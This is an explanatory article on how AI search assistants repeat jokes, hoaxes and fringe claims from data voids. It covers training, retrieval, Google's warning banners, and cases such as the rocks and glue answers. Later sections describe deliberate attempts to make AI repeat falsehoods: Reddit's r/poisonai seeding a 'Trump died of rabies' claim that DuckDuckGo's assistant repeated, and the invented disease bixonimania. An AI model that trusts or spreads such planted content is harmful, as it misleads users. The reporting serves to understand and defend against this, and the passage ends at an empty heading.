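# How AI assistants should answer questions where online sources are mostly jokes or fringe claims

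## Where an AI assistant's answers come from

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions in ordinary language. Examples include ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results. Each runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large collection of text to predict which words come next. Much of that text comes from the web, and most assistants can also fetch web pages when someone asks a question.

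Answering from online sources works well when many competent people have written about a subject, but badly for the smaller class of questions where nearly everything online is a joke, a hoax or the sincere writing of a tiny group that specialists reject. Researchers use the term "data void" for a search query with little or no credible material, so that whatever does exist dominates the results. An assistant that answers from such material can state nonsense in the same tone it uses for established facts, and AI search products have already done so in public. Google counts over 2.5 billion monthly users of AI Overviews, according to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*.

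Suppose someone asks an AI assistant how often to turn a garden gnome, and the only page that answers directly is a joke thread posted on a comedy forum on 1 April, which recommends a quarter turn every season. The thread can influence the assistant's answer in two ways. Developers may have included it in the text used to train the model, months or years before anyone asked the question. Or the assistant's software may find the thread when the question arrives and give its text to the model to use in its answer, a step that engineers call retrieval. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly distinguishes between a model, such as GPT-5, and a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines models with web access and other software.

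### What the model absorbed in training

Pretraining is the first stage of training. Developers split the collected text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model repeatedly predicts the next token from the ones before it. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a penalty of 4.6. The training software then adjusts the model's weights, the numerical strengths of its internal connections, to reduce the penalty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

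The formula has no term for truth. Suppose ten pages contain the words "turn your garden gnome every", and nine continue with "season" and one with "year". If the model has nothing else to go on, it gets the lowest average penalty by giving "season" a probability of 0.9, whether experts or comedians wrote the nine pages. The surrounding words can change that probability, but only if the comedians wrote in a recognisably comic style and the signs of this remained in the training text.

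Outsiders can rarely check what data an AI model was trained on. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google choose how much to reveal, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, points out. The exceptions are a few open projects, including the model that the Allen Institute for AI documented in *Olmo 3* (2025). Web pages make up 76% of the tokens in that model's pretraining mix, while Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks make up 0.04%. The developers took the web pages from Common Crawl, a non-profit web archive, and used only those it had collected by 31 December 2024.

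One training collection started with 252.6 billion documents. Filters for spam, adult content, unsuitable length, stray symbols, repetition and languages other than English cut this to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates cut it to 9.7 billion. Another program then graded the remaining pages for quality by comparing them with samples of good and ordinary text, but none of these steps checked whether the pages were true. Removing duplicates reduces a joke that 500 sites copied word for word to roughly one document. If 500 people retell the joke in their own words, however, it still counts as 500 documents, because the software looks for matching text. Forum posts can also make up a sizeable share of training data. Posts from the discussion site Reddit supplied 11.9% of the 60-billion-token collection used in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), a research project on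 small models.

Much of what would help a human reader is lost before the model sees a page. Web pages arrive as HTML, the code that tells a browser how to lay them out, and extraction tools reduce that code to plain text. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) lists navigation bars, hidden elements and visual styling among the clutter that developers want to remove, and *AICC* (2025), which describes a rival extraction tool, adds sidebars and footers. Removing these is sensible, but they are also where a satirical site tends to put its disclaimer and where a forum shows which board a post appeared on. Which pages are kept also depends on the tool. When Li and colleagues applied the same filters to the output of three common extractors, 61% of the surviving pages survived under only one of the three. This hardly matters for a subject with thousands of good pages, but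 if only one sensible page about gnomes exists, the choice of extractor may determine whether the model learns from it.

Pretraining usually leaves out the site's address too. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) observe in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* that ordinary pretraining treats a meme about Apple's Tim Cook no longer cooking as equivalent to a biography of him, as it does all documents. They put each page's web domain in front of its text for the first 90% of training. A small model trained this way matched a standard model's average test performance with 33% less data. This is decent evidence that the address carries information that a model doesn't learn from the text alone, or learns only slowly.

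Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of texts, and they commonly add a stage that rewards the answers human raters prefer. This training gives the assistant the orderly, helpful voice it uses in nearly every reply, and can also teach it to say that it does not know. But no set of examples covers every odd question, so when asked about gnomes, the model still depends on what it learned in pretraining.

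### The gnome question goes through a web search

An AI assistant can search the web or answer from the model alone, and products differ in when they search. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) reports that Perplexity's Sonar model searched the web before every answer, while OpenAI's GPT-4o with a search tool did so for only some questions. The documentation for Anthropic's *Web search tool* describes Claude as searching for things that are recent or liable to change, and answering directly when the request draws on stable knowledge. Gnome care looks like stable household knowledge, so the assistant might well not search, in which case everything in the previous section applies.

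If the model searches, it first rewrites the question as search queries. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a biotech researcher's question about cancer drugs, which becomes "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025". Google's guide for website owners describes sending several related queries at once. For example, a question about a weedy lawn might produce one query about herbicides, another about chemical-free removal and a third about prevention. In *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026), Chen and Koudas of the University of Toronto measured this step by sending 651 questions about home internet service to the engines' programming interfaces. ChatGPT wrote about four queries per question and kept 43% of the question's words. For the gnome, the queries might be "garden gnome rotation frequency" and "garden ornament sun fading". If the person had written "my brother-in-law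 swears that you have to turn them", the rewrite would probably drop the hint that someone is joking.

A search engine then ranks pages against those queries. Among pages of the same website, Chen and Koudas found more citations for those whose title or best paragraph closely matched the questions people ask (14.1% and 15.5% more, respectively, for each standard deviation of improvement). These figures are associations from a commercial subject with plenty of pages, but if the pattern holds for subjects with few pages, jokes could outrank accurate sources. A comedy thread titled "How often should you turn your garden gnome?" matches the question far more closely than a museum's page on light damage to painted clay, which contains the real answer. Rank matters a great deal for citation, since ChatGPT cited 43.8% of the pages at the top of its list and 3.5% of those in places 11 to 20.

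Next, software gives the model some text, often only part of a page. In the test system built for *SAGEO Arena* (2026), as in many real ones, the software cuts documents into passages and retrieves those. *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (2026) describes an intermediate stage in which a model answers from summaries of the pages. More of the context can survive here than in training. Anthropic's tool provides each result's address, title, text and date. But the date is that of the last update, so a thread started on 1 April may carry the date of its latest reply. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* warns that results from stored pages may not show when the system saved them. The layout is mostly lost, and so is the rest of the thread, perhaps including a reply that would have shown that the post was a joke.

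The only remaining clues to tone are in the passage itself, and deadpan writing gives few. Reichman, Avsian and colleagues (2024) point out in *Emotional RAG LLMs* that most tests of retrieval use neutral, Wikipedia-style text, whereas the open web is full of sarcasm that a model has to interpret before it can answer from it. Seeing the site's name may also help less than one would hope. When Chen and Koudas revealed the publishers of otherwise identical product descriptions, ChatGPT's model changed its rankings only 1.3 times as much as it did when they reran the same prompt. But this was a small model ranking products, and the name of a famous satirical newspaper might well have more effect.

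Finally, the model writes one answer. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) note that the answer may use a retrieved page's content without a link, use the content and link to it, list the link alone, or leave the page out. Most pages are left out. In Chen and Koudas's measurements, ChatGPT consulted 26 pages per question and cited three. The reader therefore doesn't see most of the other results. Guerra and colleagues point out that on an ordinary results page, a person can notice the odd mix of blogs and fringe forums and the lack of any reputable source, and may doubt the claims as a result, but a fluent paragraph gives no such warning.

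Links are a partial remedy at best. Over 90 days, Chen and Koudas found no citation in 31% of ChatGPT's answers, 16% of Gemini's and 96% of Perplexity's. They collected the answers through programming interfaces, and the consumer products may behave differently. People also rarely click links. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* drew on the browsing of 900 US adults. In March 2025, they clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of searches that showed an AI summary, compared with 15% of searches without one. According to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*, they followed a link inside the summary about 1% of the time.

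An answer can also combine what the model learned in training with what it finds online. In 46% of the cases where ChatGPT named an internet provider that the question had not mentioned, none of the cited pages named that provider. Chen and Koudas attribute these mentions to the model's training. An answer about gnomes could likewise take its facts about paint from a museum and its timetable from a joke in the training text, then end with a single link to a respectable source.

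### Four situations that call for different answers

An assistant may meet the gnome question in any of these states of the web:

1. No sources: nobody has written about turning garden gnomes, and the search returns only shops that sell them.
2. Only jokes: every page that addresses the question is the comedy thread or a retelling of it.
3. Only sincere fringe sources: a small society of gnome owners teaches, in earnest, that a gnome facing north for a year brings damp into the house.
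4. Good sources outnumbered by bad ones: a museum conservator explains that sunlight fades painted clay and that turning the figure evens out the wear, and forty joke pages surround the article.

We call it satirical consensus when most or all of the pages on a question are jokes, because at a glance the jokes look like agreement. The society's theory about damp is a fringe claim, meaning that a small community sincerely believes it and people with relevant expertise reject or ignore it.

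The right reply depends on what sources exist. If there are none, an assistant that names an interval is making it up. If there are only jokes, a useful reply mentions the joke and says that it is one, since the person asking may well have seen it and wondered about it. Some people do believe the damp theory, so an answer can report who holds it without endorsing it. Once the conservator has written that article, it is also wrong to answer that nobody knows.

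What an assistant should say depends on which situation it is in, but it may not be able to tell. In several of these cases, the model may have the same three short passages in front of it, all recommending a turn every season. Bad results also don't prove that nothing better exists. When Chen and Koudas put the same questions to ChatGPT twice on the same day, its two sets of search queries overlapped by 2.7% and the cited pages by 15%. An assistant could therefore find the conservator's article once and miss it when asked the same question later that day.

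## Data voids: questions that credible sources have not answered

In three of the four gnome situations, no credible page answers the question. Search engines had this problem years before AI assistants did. In the Data & Society essay *Making Sense of Data Voids* (2024), the researcher danah boyd recalls how conspiracy theorists, supplement sellers and hate groups were trying in 2016 to take over Google's results for terms that hardly anyone used. Michael Golebiewski, a project manager at Microsoft's search engine Bing, was watching these attempts with boyd and coined the term "data void" for the gaps the groups exploited.

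Golebiewski and boyd (2018), in *Data Voids*, use "data void" to describe search terms for which the relevant data is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". These terms fall between "basketball", which has a practically endless supply of pages, and a random string of letters, which has none. For example, Bing and Google each reported tens of thousands of results for Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of roughly 500 people, but the first page held mostly entries that weather, property and directory sites generate automatically for every town in the country. Anyone who wrote a few pages about the town, and knew a little about how to raise their ranking, could have got them onto the first page. That page is nearly all that matters, since fewer than 3% of Bing queries led anyone to look at the second.

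### Five ways in which a void opens

In the expanded 2019 edition of *Data Voids*, Golebiewski and boyd distinguish five types of data void. They note that most voids do no harm until something makes many people search for the same term at once.

Breaking news creates data voids most abruptly. Almost nobody had searched for Sutherland Springs, Texas, before a gunman attacked a church there in November 2017. Within hours, people coordinating on online forums posted on Twitter and Reddit to link the town, and then the gunman, to the left-wing Antifa movement, because they knew that search engines fall back on those two sites when nothing better exists. Newsweek reported on the campaign under a headline that began "'Antifa' Responsible for Sutherland Springs Murders" and attributed the claim to far-right media only in its last words. Search results cut those words off, and Nieman Lab's *Watch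 your language* (2019) showed Google still displaying the headline two years later.

Manipulators can also invent a phrase and fill the web with pages about it before anyone else has heard of it. Golebiewski and boyd call such phrases strategic new terms. According to the Resource Centre on Media Freedom in Europe, members of conspiracy forums coined "crisis actors" to accuse survivors and parents of faking the 2012 Sandy Hook school shooting. After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, CNN's Anderson Cooper asked a student about the theory so that the student could deny it. Viewers looked up the phrase and found years of conspiracy material, because hardly any news organisation had used it.

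Some data voids form around outdated terms, which people keep searching for after writers have stopped using them. Search engines favour recent pages, so the next person to write about an old term has a good chance of ranking first. *Agnotology and Epistemological Fragmentation* (boyd, 2019), a talk to librarians, gives "social justice" as an example of such a term. A student who hears it in class and searches for it on YouTube may first find a polished video from PragerU, a conservative organisation, that presents the idea as a sham. The example is odd because universities still use the term constantly, though they rarely make YouTube videos about it.

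Fragmented concepts arise when two groups use different terms for the same thing, so people read different authors depending on which term they search for. The closest example in boyd's talk is "death tax", a phrase that the political strategist Frank Luntz promoted in the 1990s. Someone who searches for "estate tax" is asking about the same tax but may never see the same pages.

Problematic queries are disturbing searches that have long returned bad results. In late 2016, journalists noticed that Google's top result for "Did the Holocaust happen?" was a neo-Nazi website that denied the Holocaust.

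Some voids are easier to fill than others. Reporters fill a breaking-news void within hours or days, but too late for the first people who searched. Golebiewski and boyd thought search companies could deal with outdated terms and problematic queries much more easily than with new terms or breaking news, and that fragmented concepts raised even harder questions.

### Why ranking cannot make up for missing pages

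A ranking algorithm puts existing pages in order, so even if they are all bad, one of them still comes first. Search engines were built to return something. When Golebiewski and boyd began their work, boyd recalls, no search engine ever notified people that there wasn't enough information.

*Is Google's eagerness to answer questions promoting more falsehood online?* (Maher, 2017) explains how a Holocaust denial page could outrank credible ones. Google used more than 200 factors to rank pages, and one of the first was how well a page responded to the specific question. The best websites on the Holocaust explained in detail how, when and where it happened, but didn't address whether it happened, because their authors knew that it did. They therefore looked like a poor match for that question, while the deniers' page had that question as its title. Google also weighed credibility, but this could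 not help much when the credible sites did not appear to offer an answer. Maher, a sociologist, had no access to Google's code, but his account fits what people saw. The proposed remedy was for the US Holocaust Memorial Museum to publish a page with the same title.

Ranking by freshness does no better in a data void. The newest page often comes from someone trying to control what people find when they search for the term, and its date doesn't show whether the author knows the subject. Good pages about an outdated term are old by definition, so this method ranks them lower. Freshness is a better guide for topics like the weather, where yesterday's page is useless.

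Links from other sites are a better signal, but they help only once someone respected has written a page. In 2004 a group of marketers held a contest to reach the top of Google for "nigritude ultramarine", a phrase that had never appeared on the web. Specialists published many pages containing it, but the blogger Anil Dash beat them with one post that he asked readers to link to. Nieman Lab found the post still in first place 15 years later. Link-based ranking had worked as intended by placing a known writer above spammers, but because the phrase meant nothing, the links could measure only Dash's popularity.

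Deleting bad pages doesn't fix a data void, because new ones can take their place. Golebiewski and boyd give the example of "black on white crime", a phrase that hardly anyone outside white supremacist circles used on a website before 2015. That year Dylann Roof murdered nine Black churchgoers in Charleston, having written in a manifesto that a Google search for the phrase had permanently changed him. News coverage of the manifesto then added other sources to the search results, and white nationalists moved on to a new phrase. Credible authors can fill a void once they know about it, but they can't write about phrases that nobody has coined yet.

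### Censorship, floods and unanswerable questions

Several other situations look like a data void to someone using a search engine. One is censorship, in which a credible answer exists but someone is hiding it. If a government ordered search engines to drop the conservator's article on fading gnomes, the results page might look the same as if the article had never existed, but a person in another country or in a library could still find it.

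A topic flooded with falsehoods also has plenty of good material. Health agencies have published a great deal about vaccines, including videos. According to boyd, anti-vaccine activists responded by commenting on both those videos and their own, watching them together and linking them, so that YouTube would recommend one after the other. Here the two sides compete over what people see first. A useful test is to ask how much one more good page would change the search results. It might change the whole first page for Harrold-Oklaunion, but it would change almost nothing for vaccines.

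The Holocaust query is a data void by that test, even though libraries hold many books on the subject. A void is therefore specific to the wording of a query, and the topic as a whole may be very well covered.

Some unanswerable questions are not data voids. Nobody knows what became of the crew of the Mary Celeste, the ship found drifting in the Atlantic in 1872, but careful writers have set out the evidence and explained its limits, so a searcher can learn that the mystery is unsolved. By contrast, anyone who knows about paint and sunlight could answer the gnome question, but perhaps nobody has.

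In the 2024 essay, boyd borrows a more general scheme from agnotology, the study of ignorance. It covers things nobody knows yet, things people have forgotten or lost, and things others have deliberately obscured by creating confusion. To these boyd adds knowledge that isn't available in public, machine-readable form. For example, a gnome factory's care leaflet in a museum drawer would be a good source, but a search engine couldn't find it.

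Deliberate data voids concerned boyd most. In the 2019 talk, boyd argued that one of the best ways to manufacture ignorance is to make doubtful content easier to reach than scientific content. Manipulators first create many pages around a term, then push the term into the news at the right moment so that people will search for it. Librarians and scholars could not just put good material on their own websites and wait for visitors. By 2024 boyd was warning against the oversimplified idea that a bad search result turns an ordinary person into an extremist. People who feel isolated are more vulnerable, and they are often looking for company as much as information. On this view, critics who blamed only the companies' algorithms had overlooked both the manipulators and the people searching.

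### A question too silly for experts

The question "How often should you turn a garden gnome?" is a data void by the wording of the 2018 definition, since the relevant data is limited or absent. Yet it fits none of the five types. No news event prompted it, nobody coined a term to mislead people, and its words are neither outdated nor disturbing. Golebiewski and boyd were mostly interested in manipulation, and by "problematic" they meant content that is conspiratorial, extremist, hateful, terroristic, graphic or illicit, a list that does not include jokes. They mention "underwater basket weaving", an absurd pastime that people write about far less than basketball, but do not settle whether it is a data void.

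Experts may leave a question unanswered because they don't think it worth their time. Stimpunks' *Data Void* reprints a post from the blog Hapgood about the "Kalergi Plan", a white supremacist conspiracy theory about immigration to Europe. People who know European history seldom mention Kalergi, because he was insignificant, so nearly everyone who writes about the supposed plan believes in it. Conservators presumably also think gnome rotation too minor to discuss. In both cases, the experts' silence isn't evidence for or against the claim.

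It therefore makes sense to call the gnome question a void, but the usual remedy suits it badly. Golebiewski and boyd want search companies and authors to anticipate risky voids and fill them with good content, and they held events to produce material for particular voids. No institution will answer every silly question people might ask, so a broader search may be more practical. Google's *Reliable results on Search* advises people to try more general words, since few sources may have used the specific ones. Nobody has written seriously about turning gnomes, but a search for "sunlight fading painted clay" might well find something by a conservator.

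### Searching can make false news more believable

Data voids would matter less if people could tell when search results are unreliable. Kevin Aslett of the University of Central Florida and five colleagues tested whether they can in five experiments, published in *Nature* in December 2023. Each experiment had between 1,130 and 4,252 participants, according to Nieman Lab's *Asking people to “do the research” on fake news stories makes them...* (2024). Participants read recent news articles and judged whether each was true. Six professional fact-checkers had rated many of the articles false or misleading.

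The first experiment described in *New Research Suggests Online Search Can Increase Belief in Misinformation* (Iyer, 2023) gives the clearest evidence because it had a control group. Researchers encouraged a random group of participants to search online before judging articles and told the rest not to. Searching raised the probability of rating a false article as true by 19%. In the second experiment, each participant judged articles before and after searching. Of those who had correctly rated a false article as false, 17.6% switched to true, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly rated it true switched to false. This evidence is weaker because some people will change an answer whenever someone asks them twice.

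Time did not help much. When the articles were three to six months old and fact-checkers had had time to catch up, 18% more people still rated a false story as true after searching. For articles about COVID-19 in June 2020, the increase was 20%. The 17.6% is not directly comparable with these two figures, because it is the share of people who switched, while they are increases in belief.

The fifth experiment had 1,677 participants and used a browser extension to record what Google showed them. The researchers compared two groups of searchers with the people who had not searched. In one group, at least 10% of the links went to news sites with a score below 60 from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. In the other, the first ten links all came from sites scoring above 85. Searching increased belief in false articles only in the group with the unreliable results. This is consistent with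 data voids being the cause, but the researchers did not assign the results at random. People less skilled at using the internet were more likely to get unreliable results, and they may also have been more likely to believe what they read. The two groups also covered only 42% of searchers' judgements.

The results depended heavily on how people worded their searches. About 9% of queries were just the article's headline or web address. When people searched for a false article this way, 77% of their queries returned at least one unreliable site in the top ten results, compared with 21% of other queries. One false article claimed that lockdowns and vaccine mandates were creating an "engineered famine". Searches that included both words led people into a data void, with 63% returning an unreliable result, while no search for "famine" without "engineered" returned one.

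An AI assistant that rewrites the question before it searches could therefore avoid a data void or end up in one. If it cuts "engineered" as a loaded word, it will probably find competent reporting on hunger, but if it keeps the word because it is the most distinctive one in the question, it will find pages by the people who coined the term.

Searching does not always backfire. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people watched misleading videos about the pandemic and then looked for information online. Their average rating of the videos' credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9 after the search. The sample was small, and the study compared the same people's ratings before and after searching, but the result is compatible with the fifth experiment if these viewers mostly found decent pages.

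### Google's warning banners

Search engines can also warn people when results are poor. In 2022, Google extended its warnings to searches where its systems lacked high confidence in the overall quality of the results. The banner read, "It looks like there aren't many great results for this search." Google already had a similar banner for searches with few matching pages and another for fast-moving news.

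*Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (Robertson, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports how often these warnings appeared for 1.4 million different queries, collected from social media posts that linked to search results. The researchers ran every query on Google in October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024. About 1% produced a banner, but roughly 98% or more of those banners warned only that few pages matched. The warning about low-quality results appeared for 301 queries (0.021%) in the first round and for 0.015% in the second.

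The warning did not appear at all in the third round. Google seems to have dropped it around August 2024, although the average quality score of the websites in the results had barely improved, from 0.782 to 0.792 on a scale from 0 to 1. The query "vril lizards droning process", which concerns a conspiracy theory about parasitic lizards, lost its warning but still returned much the same kind of site.

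The warning appeared inconsistently even while Google was using it. In June 2024 the researchers repeated the 301 queries roughly every four hours until they had 73 sets of results. Forty queries produced the warning every time, 166 never did, and 90 produced it only some of the time. "Mrna prions", a search that led to anti-vaccine articles, triggered it 56 times out of 73. People could also avoid the warning by limiting a search to one website, even one with a quality score of zero.

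Robertson and colleagues then estimated how many voids Google had missed. They trained a model on the pages that had carried the low-quality warning and used it to look for similar ones. With at least 90% confidence, the model flagged 1.16% of results pages in October 2023 and 0.44% in March 2024, about 58 and 29 times as many as Google had flagged. A simpler rule, which flagged any page whose websites had an average score of 0.5 or less, flagged 0.83% and 0.72% in the same months.

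The totals are similar, but they often cover different pages. Only 17.9% of the pages that carried Google's warning in October 2023 fell below the 0.5 cut-off. The multiples of 29 and 58 also depend on the confidence threshold the researchers chose, and they trained the model on warnings that Google had placed inconsistently. We can safely conclude that Google left many poor results pages unmarked, but not how many. The percentages also don't apply to ordinary searches, because people had posted these queries on social media, sometimes to lead others into a data void.

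This method would probably miss the gnome thread too. In the first round, only about 890,000 results pages included a rated website other than a social media platform. Comedy forums and hobby blogs often have no rating, so a results page full of their jokes might get no score.

### How little is too little, and who decides

Golebiewski and boyd don't specify how few credible pages there must be for a data void to exist. In the fourth gnome situation, the search returns one good article by a conservator and forty joke pages. This is a void if the term means that poor material dominates the results, but not if it means that nothing credible exists. An assistant that judged the results by their average quality would warn the reader that no good answer was available, even though its search had returned the conservator's article.

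Whether a query has a data void may also change from month to month. Robertson and colleagues found that, on average, only about 36% of the pages Google returned for a query in October 2023 were still in the results in March 2024. A finding that a void exists applies only to the wording, search engine and date tested.

Credibility is even harder, because someone has to judge it. Aslett's team relied on a company's ratings of news sites. Robertson and colleagues used scores for 11,519 websites that other researchers had combined from existing ratings. Google did not publish the rules behind its banner. The 2019 report acknowledged that for politically charged content, "any decision by search engine designers becomes political itself", as quoted in Diggit Magazine's *Data voids*.

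Rating whole websites creates a problem even for non-political topics. Such ratings would rank a respected newspaper's April Fools' article on gnome rotation above the unrated blog of someone who has spent thirty years repainting faded gnomes.

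## Cases where AI search repeated jokes and hoaxes as fact

In 2025, Google's AI Overviews presented an April Fools' story as fact. The feature was already known for this kind of mistake. Within two weeks of its release to everyone in the United States in May 2024, people were sharing screenshots of answers that recommended eating rocks and putting glue on pizza.

### Rocks, highlighters and glue

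When someone asked how many rocks to eat each day, Google's AI Overview answered that geologists recommend "at least one small rock a day". The A.V. Club's *Google’s AI really is that stupid, feeds people answers from The Onion* traced the wording to a 2021 headline in The Onion, a satirical newspaper. Google said a geological software company had also republished the satire on its website, and that the AI Overview linked to "one of the only websites that tackled the question".

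The copy no longer carried The Onion's name, which was the best clue that the article was a joke. On a geology company's website, an article about what geologists advise looks like professional advice. The company's serious pages may also have helped the joke rank. Google's current spam policies mention a general presumption that a page matches the quality of the other pages on its domain, though a similar rule may not have applied in 2024.

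Another user asked what colour highlighters the CIA uses, and the AI Overview answered "black". The answer came from a 2005 Onion joke, which depends on the reader knowing that the agency blacks out passages in documents it releases. The one-word answer left out everything that would have let the user recognise the joke.

When asked about cheese sliding off pizza, Google's AI Overview suggested a way to make the sauce tackier: "you can also add about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue". 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith* traced the suggestion to an 11-year-old comment by a Reddit user named Fucksmith. Readers of the thread could see the username, but the summary omitted it. The word "also" suggests that the glue came after more sensible advice, which would have made it look like another ordinary cooking tip.

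Unlike the other two, the pizza question was not a data void. Google used the joke even though cooks have written a great deal of serious material about pizza, so one more good page would hardly have changed the results.

Some bad answers from the same weeks repeated false claims that some people sincerely believe, rather than jokes. The A.V. Club also reported an AI Overview that named Barack Obama as the only Muslim US president.

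### Google's explanation and fixes

Google responded with a blog post that gave three usual reasons for bad AI Overviews: the system misreads the query, misreads a nuance of language on a web page, or has little good information to use. Google called the rocks question a data void and blamed the glue answer on "sarcastic or troll-y content from discussion forums". It also said that AI Overviews generally do not make things up the way other AI products might, because they are built to show only information that top web results support.

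The AI Overview that recommended eating rocks reported its source accurately, but that is a weak defence because the source was a joke. Accuracy measures that only check claims against their cited sources have the same problem. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries*, describes an analysis in which one in nine claims in AI Overviews lacked support in the cited source. That is a serious error rate for a product that Google designed to rely on its sources. But the supported claims could also be false, since the advice to eat a small rock every day would have counted as supported.

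Google also complained that people had shared a very large number of faked screenshots. It said AI Overviews never gave the dangerous answers that some of them implied about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant, and depression, and it advised anyone who saw such a screenshot to run the search themselves. A screenshot alone is therefore poor evidence. Failing to reproduce the answer is also poor evidence that a screenshot was faked, because Google was removing bad answers at the time and a real one might already have been gone. The rocks and glue cases are well established because Google acknowledged both. The highlighter case rests on press reports and on posts by Ben Collins, one of The Onion's owners.

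Google announced more than a dozen technical changes. It improved its detection of nonsensical queries so they would not trigger an AI Overview, and limited the use of satire and humour. It reduced the use of forum posts and other user-generated content where they could give misleading advice. It also showed fewer AI Overviews for types of query where they had not helped, and tightened its rules for health queries.

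Google published no error rates from before and after these changes. It said its own tests found AI Overviews about as accurate as featured snippets, the older boxes that quote a web page above the results, but did not say how accurate either was. It also reported content policy violations on fewer than one in seven million unique queries with an AI Overview. That figure covers harmful or obscene answers, so it would not include a false but harmless statement about CIA stationery.

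The changes were a sensible response to jokes from The Onion and Reddit, but they are less likely to catch an April Fools' joke on a website that is otherwise serious.

### A prank that outlived its correction

Ben Black runs Cwmbran Life, a community news site for a town in Wales, and from 2018 he published a made-up story every 1 April. In 2020 he wrote that Guinness World Records had recognised Cwmbran for having the most roundabouts per square kilometre, and included an invented figure and a quote from an invented resident. That afternoon he changed the article to say it was a prank.

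By the next day, a larger national news site had copied the story without his permission. Black tried to have the copy removed, but it stayed online. According to the BBC's *Google AI presented my April Fools' story as real news*, on 1 April 2025 he searched for his old stories and found an AI Overview that said Cwmbran reportedly had the world's highest concentration of roundabouts. A learner-driver website with the same claim appeared below it. Google said it was looking into the matter.

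Black was right to correct the story quickly, but his correction changed only his own page. Copies made that morning lacked the note. Counting pages would make the error worse, since one page now called the story a prank and at least two presented it as fact. The word "reportedly" did not help either, because readers still couldn't tell who had reported the claim or whether anyone had checked it. Checking with Guinness World Records could have settled the matter.

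### Satirical consensus

When other sites copy a joke, the copies can look like a consensus. In the rocks case, the two websites that appeared to give the same advice had both published the same article, and doctors and geologists had no reason to write a page that disagreed.

In 2026, the roughly 45,000 members of the Reddit group r/poisonai were deliberately posting absurd claims in the hope that AI systems would repeat them. One of their favourites was that US Vice President JD Vance had died of rabies. Jezebel's *Pranksters Successfully Trick DuckDuckGo's AI Into Telling People Trump Died of Rabies* (2026) recounts a version in which Vance bit Donald Trump at Trump's request, because Trump hoped to gain superpowers. A fake news site called WKNA49, which seems to run largely on AI, then published a story based on the group's posts.

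In June 2026, Search Assist, the AI answer feature of the search engine DuckDuckGo, told users that Trump had died of rabies on 7 June. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) records that the answer cited the WKNA49 article and an ABC News report. The WKNA49 article had repeated a joke, and the ABC report was about an Ohio man who had died of rabies and did not mention Trump. According to DuckDuckGo's help pages, Search Assist links to one or two sources, so a reader would have seen what looked like two news organisations confirming Trump's death.

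Members of the Reddit group knew they were joking, and the group's name made this fairly clear to visitors. WKNA49 removed that clue when it rewrote the joke as news. DuckDuckGo corrected the answer, said that Search Assist had been "deliberately tricked", and planned further updates.

This case is weak evidence about the best AI models. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* (Dellinger, 2026) lists small, cheap models such as GPT-5.4 nano and Claude 4.5 Haiku among those DuckDuckGo uses for its AI tools. But the search was also difficult, and a better model would have to notice why. News organisations write about the president every day, but they do not publish articles saying that he doesn't have rabies. As with "Did the Holocaust happen?", the pages that matched the question best came from the people making the false claim.

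### Bixonimania, a disease that did not exist

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a disease to show students how information gets into language models. The disease, bixonimania, supposedly gave people sore eyes and pink eyelids after too much screen time. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that her team began publicizing it in early 2024 with two posts on the blogging site Medium and two papers on a preprint server, where researchers share work before peer review.

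The papers contained many signs that they were fake. At least one included the sentence "This entire paper is made up." The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", and his university and its city do not exist. The authors thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise and acknowledged funding from the Sideshow Bob Foundation, named after a villain in *The Simpsons*.

In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched it. Some test questions named the disease, while others mentioned only discoloured eyelids and blue light.

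The name "bixonimania" was a data void because nobody else had used the word, so a search for it could find only what the team had written. Red eyelids, however, are a common complaint with plenty of good medical pages. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says that a chatbot given only the symptoms first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania after she ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen. A patient who had never heard of the disease could therefore be given it as a diagnosis, but only after a fairly long conversation.

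Osmanovic Thunström attributes the result mainly to training, since developers use the web archive Common Crawl. Retrieval is at least as likely for the earliest answers, because the chatbots were describing the disease within months of its invention, and developers normally stop collecting training text well before they release a model. If the chatbots did retrieve the texts, they may have received a passage about symptoms without the one about the Starship Enterprise, or they may have received the whole paper and ignored the jokes. The published answers don't show which of the four texts each chatbot used.

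Three researchers at a medical institute in India also missed the clues and cited the preprints in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal. Osmanovic Thunström believes this made language models more likely to treat the disease as real, because a journal now mentioned it by name. That is plausible, but the experiment did not separate the effect of the journal from that of the original texts. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that the preprint server took down both papers and that *Cureus* retracted the article that had cited them.

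### The hot-dog champion

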